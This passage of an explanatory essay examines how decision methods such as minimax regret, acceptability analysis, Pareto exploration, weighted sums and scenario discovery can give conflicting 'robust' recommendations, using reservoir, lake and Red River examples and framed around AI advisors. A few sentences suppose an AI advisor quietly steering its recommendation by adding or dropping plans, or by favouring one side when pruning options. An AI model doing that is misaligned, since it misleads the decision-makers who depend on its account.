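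By symmetry, B would beat C if only those two plans were available. So C loses to each of the other plans in a two-way comparison but wins when all three are available. This breaks Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option chosen from a list also be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. The University of Washington's *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* includes an exercise in which philosophy students show that minimax regret violates this condition.

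The switch is defensible if B belonged on the list, because regret measures what people lose compared with what they could have had, and the anglers do have a stronger complaint against A when B was available. But an AI advisor often draws up the list itself, so it could change its own recommendation, without changing any weight or score, by adding or dropping an extreme plan that it would never recommend. Regret must also be recalculated when the options change. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of possible outcomes generally does not carry over to another, whereas a good estimate of a person's weights does.

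A weighted objective avoids this problem only if its scales stay fixed. The British guidance's scales run from the worst available plan to the best, so they can change when a plan is added or removed. With only A and C available, A scores 100 on supply and 0 on ecology, and C scores 0 and 100. At weights of 0.48 for supply and 0.52 for ecology, C leads A by 52 to 48. Adding B changes C's score to 45 on both scales and leaves A's scores unchanged, so A now leads C by 48 to 45. Participants who use swing weighting should reset their weights when the range changes, which would prevent the reversal, but a program that rescales automatically and keeps the old weights would still produce it.

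### Counting the weights that favour each plan

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis also treats the weights as uncertain, but it counts wins instead of measuring losses. The analyst draws many sets of weights at random and ranks the plans under each. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines its main result, the rank acceptability index, as the probability that a plan takes a given place in the ranking. If every supply weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the reservoir plans get these shares:

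| Plan | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| C | 0% | 90% | 10% |

An analyst who judged plans by how often they rank first would discard C, but minimax regret selects it from the same weights and scores. Both methods can reasonably be called robust across value weights. Acceptability analysis measures how often a plan is best, while minimax regret measures how far a plan can fall short of the best one under any of the weights. An advisor that calls a plan "robust" without naming the measure has made a value choice without disclosing it.

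C looks better in the rest of the table because it is rarely last. Reporting all the ranks, not just first places, would give the people deciding a reason to look at C.

Acceptability analysis also gives central weights, which are the average of all the weights under which a plan comes first. A's central weights are 0.75 for supply and 0.25 for ecology, and B's are the reverse. C has none, because it never comes first. A reader can judge whether a plan's central weights look reasonable without stating any weights in advance.

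Calculating the percentages requires a probability distribution over weights, which *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats as an input. When nothing is known about the weights, analysts can make them all equally likely, an option that *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) describes in a study of country rankings. Even then, the percentages depend on how the scores are scaled. If the supply scores are halved, A comes first only when the supply weight is above two thirds, so its share of first places drops from 50 to 33 percent and B's rises to 67. C's share is zero under any distribution.

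An analyst could also measure the share of weights under which a plan's regret stays within some tolerance. This is a satisficing measure over weights instead of futures. With a tolerance of 0.3, A passes for 65 percent of weights and C for 50 percent, but with a tolerance of 0.5, A passes for 75 percent and C for 90 percent. In this example, the person who sets the tolerance therefore determines which plan looks more robust.

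### Pareto sets grow with the number of objectives

Pareto exploration needs no weights, nor a range or distribution for them, but it eliminates fewer plans as the number of objectives rises. Suppose plan D scores 0.4 on supply and ecology, and C beats it on both. If the analyst adds cost as an objective and D is the cheapest plan, D becomes Pareto-optimal. Adding an objective can remove a plan from the Pareto set only if that plan tied with another on all the earlier objectives.

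The share of plans that are Pareto-optimal grows quickly with the number of objectives. If scores were independent random numbers, the chance that one plan beat another on every objective would be one in four with two objectives and one in 1,024 with ten. Out of 100 such plans, about 5 would be Pareto-optimal with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Scores in real problems are not independent, so the actual numbers differ, and are higher when objectives conflict. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) says that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, and that comparing solutions can be overwhelming even with three or four objectives.

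When an advisor respects disagreement by adding each group's concern as an objective, the list of surviving plans grows. Somebody then has to cut 400 plans down to the five or six that a committee can discuss. Osika and colleagues review tools for this, including methods that group similar plans or look for rules separating preferred plans from the rest. If an AI advisor does the cutting, its selection can favour one side just as a weight would. The bias may be harder to find because every plan shown is Pareto-optimal.

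### The case for one declared objective

Given these difficulties, there is a serious case for writing down one objective and defending it. Part of that case is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

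Harsanyi's conditions weigh against choosing C. Anyone who values the reservoir plans by a weighted sum of the raw scores rates a fair coin toss between A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.45, whatever the weights. If everyone in the valley values the plans this way, a group that picks C when it could have tossed the coin overrules a unanimous preference. The coin toss would also rank above C under minimax regret if it were on the list, since its maximum regret is 0.5 and C's is 0.55. Osika and colleagues likewise warn that a Pareto set can be wrong if the analyst ignores possible randomised plans.

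But the argument depends on people valuing the scores linearly. Under the square-root curve, a person with equal weights rates C at 0.67 and the coin toss at only 0.5, because the toss is certain to leave one side with nothing. Whether C is a sensible compromise or a mistake therefore depends on what people in the valley want, and can't be determined from the scores alone.

Harsanyi's theorem has other limits as a defence of a weighted objective. Its weights apply to people, and it does not determine how large those weights should be. Choosing them requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale. Economists have long disputed such comparisons, although Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that they are legitimate in the theory of voting. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. It generally fails if the parties disagree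 about probabilities as well as values, as they may under deep uncertainty.

A common way to apply the idea is to average everyone's weights, as Zilberstein and colleagues do after choosing a common scale for them. In a valley with 51 farmers at 0.6 and 49 anglers at 0.4, the average supply weight is 0.502, so A wins outright. If two farmers switched to the anglers' weight, B would win instead. Averaging is fair in one familiar sense, but a small shift in opinion can change the result from one extreme plan to the other.

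Coherence across decisions is a stronger practical argument. Suppose an advisor gives up two units of supply to gain one unit of ecology in one valley, then gives up two units of ecology to gain one of supply in the next. Together, the two valleys end up one unit worse off on both objectives. A consistent exchange rate prevents this loss. Language models could make this mistake, because the exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured shifted with the task. However, coherence only requires the rate to be consistent, and many different rates would satisfy that.

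Declared weights are also easy to audit, although a published formula can still leave its consequences unclear. The United States allocates donor lungs by ranking patients on a weighted sum of attributes, and officials are considering a similar system for hearts. A patient group can read such a formula, object to a weight and recalculate the ranking. Zilberstein and colleagues think the formula's makers, who had people compare patients' attributes, should instead have asked them what results they want from the whole system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or fairer access between regions.

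Weighted sums are also easier to learn from people. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that people prefer more of each objective to less, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. With weighted sums, known methods need a number of comparisons that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. In their heart-transplant study, none of the language-model methods they tried predicted people's choices better than weighted sums did. That result supports weighted sums for one set of people and one problem, and it may not hold where people strongly dislike extremes.

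### A choice always remains

Pareto exploration never combines the objectives, but Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this only postpones these problems, because a system that acts must still pick one policy from the Pareto set. Spizzirri considers three ways to pick and objects to each: an implicit weighting brings back the common scale the method was meant to avoid, an arbitrary pick gives up any claim to follow human values, and deferring to a person on every decision does not scale. Deferring also leaves a philosophical gap, because a person choosing something does not show that it was the right choice.

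*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) argues that an optimiser cannot recognise when options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. The usual test for incommensurability is whether someone with no preference between A and B still has none after A gets slightly better. If so, the two were not simply tied. Under a weighted total, one option always scores higher or the two tie exactly. A Pareto set includes too much, because its options can be easy to choose between. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal.

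Wang suggests giving an AI agent several sets of weights and treating a choice as settled only when every set gives the same result. For the reservoir, weights of 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 rank A and B in opposite orders, and still do if A's supply score rises from 1 to 1.05. The agent could then report a hard choice instead of a winner. However, none of the sets would rank C first, so an agent that showed only the top-ranked options would still leave C out.

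Recognising a hard choice does not settle it, a difficulty Wang calls the Resolution Problem. People sometimes settle hard choices by reconsidering what they want, but Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent do the same. It might be unwise to build one, since an agent that can revise its own objectives is harder to keep aligned with anyone else's. Wang also suggests that some value trade-offs should perhaps always be left to humans.

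Arrow's theorem appears to rule out avoiding weights by ranking the plans on each objective and combining the rankings. The theorem is usually stated for voters, but objectives can take their place. If there are at least three plans, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions: it works for every possible set of rankings, produces a consistent order, respects unanimity, compares each pair of plans without regard to the others, and does not let any one objective always decide the result.

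*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports the problems it predicts in rankings of language models. On one logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures (accuracy, speed and length of answer), Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting among the measures produced a cycle. Such cycles appeared in 51 of 57 subjects. When the ranks were averaged instead, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57.

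Arrow's theorem does not rule out a weighted objective, because its conditions apply to methods that use only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports that the result has been described as being about "trying to do too much with too little information". The reservoir plans rank A, C, B on supply and B, C, A on ecology. They would rank the same way if C scored 0.99 on both objectives, which would make it an obvious choice. Using the scores restores the missing information, but the analyst must then choose a value weight, which sets how much a point of supply is worth in points of ecology.

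The impossibility can also disappear when the options can be placed along one line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces no cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found this structure across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, so an analyst can check for it instead of assuming it is absent. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes using the Pareto set instead of a complete ranking as a common way around Arrow's theorem, but Spizzirri's objection applies to that approach.

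The objection is correct that a choice remains, but it is much weaker against an advisor than against a system that acts alone, because an advisor can leave the choice to the people responsible. Wang makes the same point about language models that only give advice, and builds the argument around systems that make the decision themselves. A reservoir plan adopted once in a decade involves few enough decisions that those people can be asked each time.

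Even a system that acts many times a day may need only one such decision. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and plotted the trade-offs between deaths, travel distance and fairness between regions. They left the choice of rule to the policy community, and once it chooses, an algorithm can rank the patients for each organ. Spizzirri's philosophical gap remains, because choosing a rule does not prove that its values are correct. A water board can act on its priorities without such proof, but it needs the authority to decide and a fair account of what it is giving up.

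Keeping the objectives separate also makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. With a single combined score, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner may think this estimate is wrong, which calls for a better model, or may accept it and still prefer to save the vase, which calls for different priorities.

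For the reservoir, an advisor could report that A ranks first if supply gets more than half the weight and B if it gets less. It could add that C does not rank first under any weights on these scales but never falls more than 0.55 short of the best plan. The water board would then have to decide which of those facts matters to it. Mathematical results cannot determine who is entitled to make that choice, which is sometimes disputed. Osika and colleagues use the example of the Nile, where Ethiopia's dam could reduce the water reaching Sudan and Egypt. An advisor could compute the Pareto set for the whole river, but the three governments would still have to agree on who picks from it.

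## Scenario discovery, tested on a simulated lake

With three plans and two objectives, a reader can work out by hand which weights make plan A a bad choice. A real analysis may have five objectives, hundreds of plans and thousands of futures, so a computer has to search for those weights. Planners mostly use scenario discovery to search physical conditions, such as flows in the Colorado River, but the algorithm works the same way on value weights.

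### Peeling away the cases that succeed

Scenario discovery has three main steps, as ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) explain in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. An analyst runs a simulation many times, varying all the uncertain conditions. The analyst then marks the runs of interest, usually those in which a plan misses a threshold. Finally, an algorithm searches for simple limits on the conditions that separate the marked runs from the others.

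The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every case. It tries cutting a thin slice, often 5 or 10 percent of the remaining cases, from either end of each condition's range, and removes the slice whose loss most improves the box, typically by raising the share of failures among the cases left. It repeats this many times, then checks whether adding a slice back would help. Two ratios measure how well a box describes the failures:

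coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all cases inside the box

A box around every case has full coverage but low density. Shrinking it usually raises density but eventually excludes some failures, so the analyst has to choose where to stop. The box must also be simple enough to explain. In an example from *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the planning software EMA Workbench, 89 of 882 simulated cases are of interest. PRIM's box holds 45 cases, all of them of interest, so its density is 100 percent and its coverage is 51 percent. But the box restricts six conditions, and ter Horst and colleagues pass on the advice that a scenario should rest on two or three.

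### The weights under which plan A fails

Suppose an analyst counts plan A as failing when its regret exceeds 0.2, and tests it at 1,000 supply weights spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Plan B beats A by more than 0.2 whenever the supply weight is below 0.4, so about 400 cases fail. PRIM, set to peel 10 percent of the remaining cases at a time, could cut from either end. Cutting the lowest weights would remove only failures, so it cuts the highest, which raises the density from 40 to 44 percent. After eight cuts, the box holds the supply weights below 0.43, with full coverage and a density of 93 percent. A ninth cut lowers the limit to 0.39 and loses 3 percent of the failures, but PRIM can then add back a thin slice and end close to the exact limit of 0.4.

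Plan A is a poor choice for anyone who would give up more than 1.5 points of supply to gain one point of ecology. An advisor that reported this alongside "choose plan A" would disclose the value choice behind the recommendation, and a farmer or an angler could check it against their own priorities. The analyst still has to choose a regret limit, here 0.2.

A fails for 40 percent of the weights, but the analyst sampled those weights evenly rather than surveying residents, so the percentage of residents who would object to A could differ. If everyone in the valley had a supply weight between 0.45 and 0.55, nobody would be in the box, while in a fishing town most people might be. The edge of the box stays at 0.4 however the analyst samples the weights, so it is safer to report than the percentage.

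Plan C shows why coverage matters. Its regret exceeds 0.2 when the supply weight is below 0.35 or above 0.65. A box around the low weights would have a density of 100 percent but a coverage of only 50 percent, and an advisor that reported only that box would warn the anglers but not the farmers. The analyst has to run PRIM again on the remaining cases to find the other half of the high-regret cases.

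PRIM's boxes fit less well when there are three or more objectives. Suppose the analyst adds a cost score on which A and B are equal. A then loses to B by more than 0.2 whenever the ecology weight exceeds the supply weight by more than 0.2. On a graph of the two weights, that boundary is a slanted line, but the sides of PRIM's boxes are parallel to the axes. Ter Horst and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on 10,000 points, with a target region shaped like a tilted rectangle with blurred edges. PRIM reached 79 percent coverage and 80 percent density. An algorithm that can make slanted cuts did only slightly better, at 80 and 84 percent, but it split the region in two and its rules were harder to explain. For value weights, it may be better to state the comparison directly, as in "A fails if ecology counts for much more than supply".

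The analyst can also sample weights and physical conditions together. Suppose a long drought cuts A's supply score to 0.5 and leaves the other plans' scores unchanged. A then fails for any supply weight below 0.53, which includes people who weigh the two objectives equally. By searching over both weights and conditions, the analyst would find that A fails in any weather at weights below 0.4, and only in a drought at weights between 0.4 and 0.53. Better forecasts could help people in the upper range decide, but would not help people below 0.4, because their objection to A is about priorities.

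### A lake that can tip

Researchers often try out these methods on a simulated lake. A town releases phosphorus into the lake each year, and larger releases bring more income. But phosphorus builds up, and past a certain level the lake tips into a polluted state that is very hard to reverse. The version in *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (2026) works as follows, where P is this year's phosphorus:

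next year's phosphorus = 0.58P + P²/(1 + P²) + the town's release + natural inflow

The lake clears 42 percent of its phosphorus each year, and the second term represents phosphorus that returns from the lake bed. If the town stops polluting and nothing else flows in, a lake at 0.5 falls to 0.49 the next year, but a lake at 0.6 rises to 0.61 and keeps rising until it reaches about 1.84. The tipping point is about 0.54.

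The equation is short enough for a language model to rebuild the lake model in code, as Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had one do in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*. No real town depends on the results, so researchers can use the lake to test how a method behaves but not whether people would accept its advice.

### One objective against five

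In *Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller compared a single-objective search with a many-objective search on the lake problem. Each plan was a 100-year schedule of pollution releases. The single-objective search maximized expected utility, which combined the town's economic gains and the damage from pollution in one formula and discounted later years. The many-objective search kept that objective and added four others: low average phosphorus, the utility of the present generation, the utility of future generations, and how reliably the lake stayed below its threshold.

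Optimising for the single objective produced one plan, and optimising for the five objectives produced 399. The researchers dropped another plan, optimised without randomness in the natural inflow, because it scored only 11 percent on reliability once the inflow varied. They picked three of the 399 to represent different residents. The table shows each plan's scores as a percentage of the range the search found, with higher always better. The single-objective plan scores slightly above that range on expected utility.

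| Plan | Low phosphorus | Expected utility | Present generation | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objective | 0.8 | 103.7 | 52.6 | 98.2 |
| High utility | 11.9 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| Compromise | 59.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 78.1 |
| Low phosphorus | 100.0 | 5.1 | 22.1 | 4.5 |

The single-objective plan is at one edge of what was possible. Compared with it, the high-utility plan gives up about a tenth of the range on expected utility and moves up a third of the range for the present generation. Some residents might refuse that exchange, but a town that saw only the single-objective plan would not know it was available.

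Singh and colleagues then measured robustness across futures using a satisficing measure with minimum requirements for economic activity, phosphorus and reliability. In 10,000 futures drawn from the inflows assumed during the search, the high-utility and compromise plans passed every time, while the single-objective and low-phosphorus plans never did. These results depend heavily on the requirements. The single-objective plan was 98 percent reliable and failed because the researchers required 99 percent. The low-phosphorus plan failed because it brought in too little income.

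The next test used 90,000 futures, 10,000 from each of nine assumptions about natural inflow. The compromise plan passed in nearly all of them, and the lake tipped in only two. The high-utility plan passed in about 67 percent. In all 30,000 futures with the highest average inflow, the lake tipped before year 20 under both the high-utility plan and the single-objective plan. The researchers didn't need PRIM to see this pattern. For the high-utility plan, the box "highest average inflow" has a density of 100 percent. Its coverage is also close to 100 percent, because the lake tipped in 33 percent of all futures under that plan and the box contains a third of all futures.

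The experiment combines two faults, which weakens Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the utility-based framing failed. The single-objective plan sits at an edge because it had one objective. It collapses at high inflows because it was optimised for lower ones, and an analyst who maximised expected utility over the wider range would probably have found a more cautious plan. The high-utility plan came from the five-objective search and collapsed in the same futures, so adding objectives does not make a plan robust across futures. Even plans close to the compromise had only medium or low robustness, so a committee that picked one of them from the display could end up with a fragile plan.

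Some of the original value choices also remained in the five objectives. Three of the objectives add up the same utility formula over different periods, with a damage multiplier of 0.08, and the researchers did not vary the formula's parameters. A resident who thought pollution damage should count twice as much could express that only indirectly, by favouring plans with less phosphorus.

The compromise came from a rule that maximises the worst score across the objectives, not from residents' choices. Singh and colleagues call this rule ad hoc because it assumes that every group would sacrifice equally. They also knew of no formal study of whether showing people such trade-offs changes their decisions.

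### Three worldviews, each solved on its own terms

The five-objective search assumes that everyone accepts the same model of the lake. Lempert and Turner (2020) drop that assumption in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*. They define a worldview as "a correlated set of values, beliefs, and policy preferences" and take three from cultural theory, a school of social science. Roughly, egalitarians think nature is fragile, individualists think it recovers well, and hierarchists think it is safe within limits that experts can manage.

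Their version of the lake model includes an economy with a traditional and a new sector, and the town can pay for job training as well as regulate pollution. Each worldview determines how the lake and the economy behave, what kind of regulation is available, and which outcomes count. The eight possible outcomes include the health of the lake, total output, unemployment in each sector and income inequality. Hierarchists and individualists use adaptive regulation, which tightens or loosens in response to recent pollution and a warning that the threshold is near. The alternative is regulation fixed at one level.

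Lempert and Turner solved the problem separately for each worldview, then judged each set of plans from the standpoint of the other two. They present the results in a utopia–dystopia matrix, which shows how a plan would turn out if the world behaved as its supporters believe and if it behaved as their opponents believe. A simplified matrix for the reservoir, with weights alone and no differences in belief, gives these regrets:

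| Plan | At the farmers' weights (0.8/0.2) | At the anglers' weights (0.2/0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A, the farmers' choice | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B, the anglers' choice | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| C, neither group's choice | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Solving the problem separately for each group produces only A and B. The matrix shows that each plan is bad for the other group, so the analyst has a reason to look for one that both could accept. C qualifies if each group will tolerate a regret of 0.4, but no plan does if they will tolerate only 0.3. Lempert and Turner likewise used their matrix to reframe the lake problem and look for adaptive plans consistent with each worldview separately, so that supporters could agree on a plan for different reasons.

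The plans differed widely in their effect on the economy, with total output ranging from about 350 to 530 in the model's units, according to Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023). They reran the worldviews for *Value personas based quantitative decision support* and got a narrower range of 380 to 500. The rerun also found just one Pareto-optimal plan for the egalitarian worldview, where the original study had found a range. For hierarchists, the relative importance of current pollution and the warning signal was reversed in some plans. The rerun used the same parameters but different optimisation software, and its random seed may also have differed, so the detailed plans are less certain than the general method.

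A worldview also mixes values with beliefs about facts. An egalitarian may object to an individualist's plan because it allows too much pollution for the sake of income, or because it assumes a higher tipping point than the lake has. The plan gets a bad score in the matrix in both cases. An AI advisor that used worldviews would therefore need to vary values and beliefs separately to tell people which kind of disagreement they have.

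### Forty-nine sets of values instead of three

Many people fit none of the three worldviews. Schönwandt and colleagues replaced them with "value personas" built from four values: wealth, protecting nature, change and conformity to rules. Each value can be low, medium or high. Wealth and nature count as opposites, so they cannot both be high or both be low. That leaves seven of the nine combinations. The same rule applies to change and conformity, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 personas.

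To turn values into objectives, the researchers gave each link between a value and an outcome 0 to 5 points. Total output, for example, got 5 for wealth and 1 for nature. They multiplied these points by how much a persona cares about each value, on a scale of 0 to 2, and converted the results into shares. The outcome with the largest share normally became a constraint, any other outcome above 10 percent became a goal, and they left the rest out of the search.

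One persona rates nature and conformity high and the other two values low. By this formula, total output gets a share of 7.4 percent, so the search for this persona's plans leaves it out, along with unemployment in both sectors. Its objectives still include protecting employment in the traditional sector and reducing inequality in employment and income. But a real person with these values might well care somewhat about total output. The researchers also adjusted the points to make the objectives vary more across personas. They published the points, so readers can check these choices.

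The personas' preferred plans were far apart, and even slightly different personas could get very different plans. The same three researchers had found a similar sensitivity in *Implementing societal values as drivers for performance indicators to improve resilience analysis* (2022). This suggests that three worldviews can miss a good deal of disagreement, but some of the variation comes from the set-up, in which a persona's values also changed the simulated lake. The critical pollution level was 0.2 for the persona that cared about nature and conformity, and 0.9 for one that disregarded nature and wanted change. All the personas restricted to fixed regulation did very badly economically, and Schönwandt and colleagues attribute this largely to the low pollution limits that came with those personas' values.

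The search also ran for only 10,000 iterations per persona, although early tests suggested a minimum of 20,000 and some personas needed about 80,000 before the results settled. Where a persona seemed to have only one acceptable plan, the search may have stopped before finding others. The study shows how widely preferences can spread, but it ended before looking for a plan robust across all 49 personas.

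### Who decides which worldviews count

Paul Stern objects to starting from theory at all. In *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support* (2021), Stern argues that deliberation is more likely to be competent and legitimate if analysts first ask stakeholders what concerns them about the decision, then build models that address those concerns. Stern adds that the complexity of Lempert and Turner's approach may make it harder to follow and trust. The objection to starting from theory applies more strongly to an AI advisor that invents the worldviews itself, because it could sort residents into positions that none of them had stated.

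*On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021) is more favourable and draws on three years of work with a small Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers grouped the views from 43 interviews into three accounts of the problem. In the first, the problem was overbuilding on the mountain, and the preferred solution was parks and hiking trails. In the second, the problem was heavier rain, and the solution was concrete barriers and holding ponds. In the third, the problem was a shortage of money, and the solution was to use cost-benefit analysis, which might mean relocating a few homes. Participants chose the account closest to their own view and rewrote it, and each group then designed a plan with technical experts. Finally, the groups negotiated a compromise from the three plans.

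This process answers much of Stern's objection because the accounts came from interviews, although they did loosely match the three worldviews. It also supports solving the problem separately for each group. Linnerooth-Bayer observes that people who change their minds in a meeting often change back when they return to their organisations and friends, so a compromise lasts longer if nobody has to give up their values to accept it.

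The Italian case is weaker evidence for the matrix itself, because the groups did not have it. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks the matrix could have helped in the final negotiation, but asks whether such sophisticated tools might keep some people from taking part. The townspeople reached their compromise without having to read a Pareto set or a table of regrets, but they did need months of preparation, experts who would work with each group, and a say in how the analysts described their views.

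## How the choice of objectives changes the answer in river simulations

The groups in the Italian town wrote their own accounts of the landslide problem before experts designed any plans. In most river studies, engineers turn people's concerns into formulas, and a computer searches for plans that score well on them. The resulting Pareto set can change with the choice of formulas, so it isn't a neutral list of what is possible, even though it contains no value weights. For example, "flood safety" can mean low average damage or a low chance of disaster, and the two formulas can produce different sets.

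### Four ways to score one river

Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, used a model of the Red River in Vietnam to test how the choice of objectives changes the answer. Four large reservoirs upstream of Hanoi generate power, supply farms and fisheries in the delta, and hold back monsoon floods. Full reservoirs generate more power and save water for the dry season, but a reservoir needs empty space to catch a flood. Dikes protect Hanoi up to a water level of 13.4 metres.

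The researchers wrote four framings of the problem, each covering hydropower, water shortages and floods. The formulas differed in how much weight they gave to bad outcomes. The researchers did not combine the goals in one economic score because one goal might then dominate unexpectedly.

| Framing | Simulated river flows | Hydropower and water shortages | Floods at Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | Average within the worst run | Average damage within the worst run |
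| Worst 1 percent | 1,000 runs of one year | Result in a 1-in-100 bad year | Level of the 100-year flood; recovery time in a 1-in-100 bad year |
| Expected value | 1,000 runs of one year | Average over all years | Level of the 100-year flood; average recovery time |
| Expected value with steady power | 1,000 runs of one year | As above, plus the year-to-year variation in hydropower | As above |

The worst-case framing was meant to satisfy Vietnam's agriculture ministry, which wanted conservative operating rules, especially for floods. A national flood-control committee suggested the damage formula, in which damage rises gently as the water level at Hanoi climbs from 6 to 11.25 metres and very steeply above that.

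The other three framings replaced damage with the level of the 100-year flood, which the river exceeds in one year out of 100 on average. They excluded any plan that let this flood rise above the dikes. They also scored recovery time, the time the water takes to fall back below 6 metres.

A plan in this study is a rule that uses the date, the total inflow and the amount of water stored in the four reservoirs to set each day's releases. Each rule has 176 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm simulates many rules, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats this until the results stop improving much. It produced a separate Pareto set for each framing. Quinn and colleagues then scored every plan on the objectives of all four framings, first with the original set of river flows and then with a new set containing 100 times as many.

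### A cautious formula that favoured hydropower

The framing meant to guard most strongly against floods produced some of the most dangerous plans. Under several of them, the 100-year flood overtopped the dikes, rising more than 2.15 metres above the 11.25-metre alarm level. These plans therefore had a more than 1 percent chance of overtopping each year, or more than 18 percent over a 20-year planning period if years are independent. Even under this framing's best flood plan, water overtopped the dikes more often than under the best flood plan from the worst-1-percent framing, although overtopping was rare under both.

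Averaging explains much of the failure. Despite its name, the worst-case framing averages flood damage over 20 years before taking the worst run. Suppose one plan causes 1 unit of damage every year, and another causes none for 19 years and then 20 units in a single flood. Both average 1 unit a year, so the formula scores them the same. In the Red River model, averaging in the dry years hid severe floods in the same way.

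The same plans scored well on hydropower in every framing. Quinn and colleagues traced this to how the plans used the reservoirs. A compromise plan from the worst-case framing kept the water level high in the large Hoa Binh reservoir to generate power and relied on the much smaller Thac Ba reservoir for flood protection. When the large reservoirs filled, they had to spill water towards Hanoi while the smaller ones still had room. The compromise plan from the worst-1-percent framing released water as the reservoirs filled, and water overtopped the dikes only when all the storage was full.

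A committee that saw only the first Pareto set could have picked its compromise plan believing that the plan balanced power and safety. The flood formula in effect favoured hydropower, although no weight in the analysis did. Consulting the agencies had not prevented this, because the ministry's wish for caution was clear and the error was in the mathematics. An AI advisor given the same wish in plain language could make the same mistake when choosing a formula.

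Fixing the error still left value choices to make. The plans from the worst-1-percent framing kept the 100-year flood below the dikes in both sets of river flows, but they generated less hydropower. They also showed a conflict between two flood risks. The best flood plan kept the highest floods down by holding the river moderately high for much of the monsoon, which puts pressure on the dikes for longer. Residents who agreed that floods mattered most could still disagree about which of these risks to accept.

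Keeping hydropower steady also meant generating less of it. The plans with the least variation generated about as much in an average year as plans from the worst-1-percent framing did in a 1-in-100 bad year. One reason is that the framing behind the steadier plans measured variation by standard deviation, which penalises unusually good years as well as bad ones.

### Why the worst case proved unstable

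A second fault of the worst-case framing was that its results changed when Quinn and colleagues scored the plans on the larger set of flows. Nearly all the plans did worse on the worst-case objectives, and flood damage worsened by far the most. The ranking also changed, and some plans that had looked relatively poor now looked relatively good. The trade-offs in the original Pareto set may therefore have depended partly on which 50 runs the computer happened to draw.

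Plans from the other three framings deteriorated about as much on this flood objective, although the algorithm had never optimised them for it. This suggests that the deterioration came from the objective itself rather than from plans fitting the original flows too closely. The larger test contained 5,000 new runs. If all 5,050 runs come from the same process, the chance that the worst one is among the original 50 is only about 1 percent. The new runs would therefore almost always include a worse one, and under the steep damage formula, a slightly higher flood causes a much larger loss.

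The larger sample barely changed the ranking for worst-case hydropower, because production can't fall below a fixed minimum. The 1-in-100 measures were also much more stable, because they estimate the same quantity at any sample size, which is roughly the tenth-worst year in 1,000 or the thousandth-worst in 100,000. Minimax regret could have the same weakness as the worst-case flood objective when losses in the futures being compared have no clear upper limit.

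### One set of results, three robust plans

To pick robust plans from a Pareto set, planners also need a robustness measure, a formula that reduces each plan's results across many futures to one number. Suppose a town is considering a new dam, a water-recycling plant or a mixture of smaller projects. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of demand each plan meets in each of four futures.

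| Plan | Wet | Normal | Dry | Severe drought | Average | Futures with at least 80% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 100 | 95 | 85 | 40 | 80 | 3 of 4 | 35 |
| Recycling | 78 | 78 | 78 | 75 | 77 | 0 of 4 | 22 |
| Mixture | 90 | 85 | 70 | 60 | 76 | 2 of 4 | 15 |

A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best plan's result in that future. In the severe drought, the dam meets 40 percent of demand and recycling meets 75 percent, so the dam's regret is 35 percentage points. The mixture has the smallest maximum regret, the dam passes the 80 percent threshold most often, and recycling has the best worst-case result. An advisor could therefore truthfully call any of the three the most robust across futures.

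Lowering the threshold from 80 to 75 percent would move recycling from last place to first on the satisficing measure, because recycling would then pass in all four futures. A satisficing measure also doesn't reflect the size of a failure, so the dam's 40 percent in the severe drought counts the same as 79 percent would.

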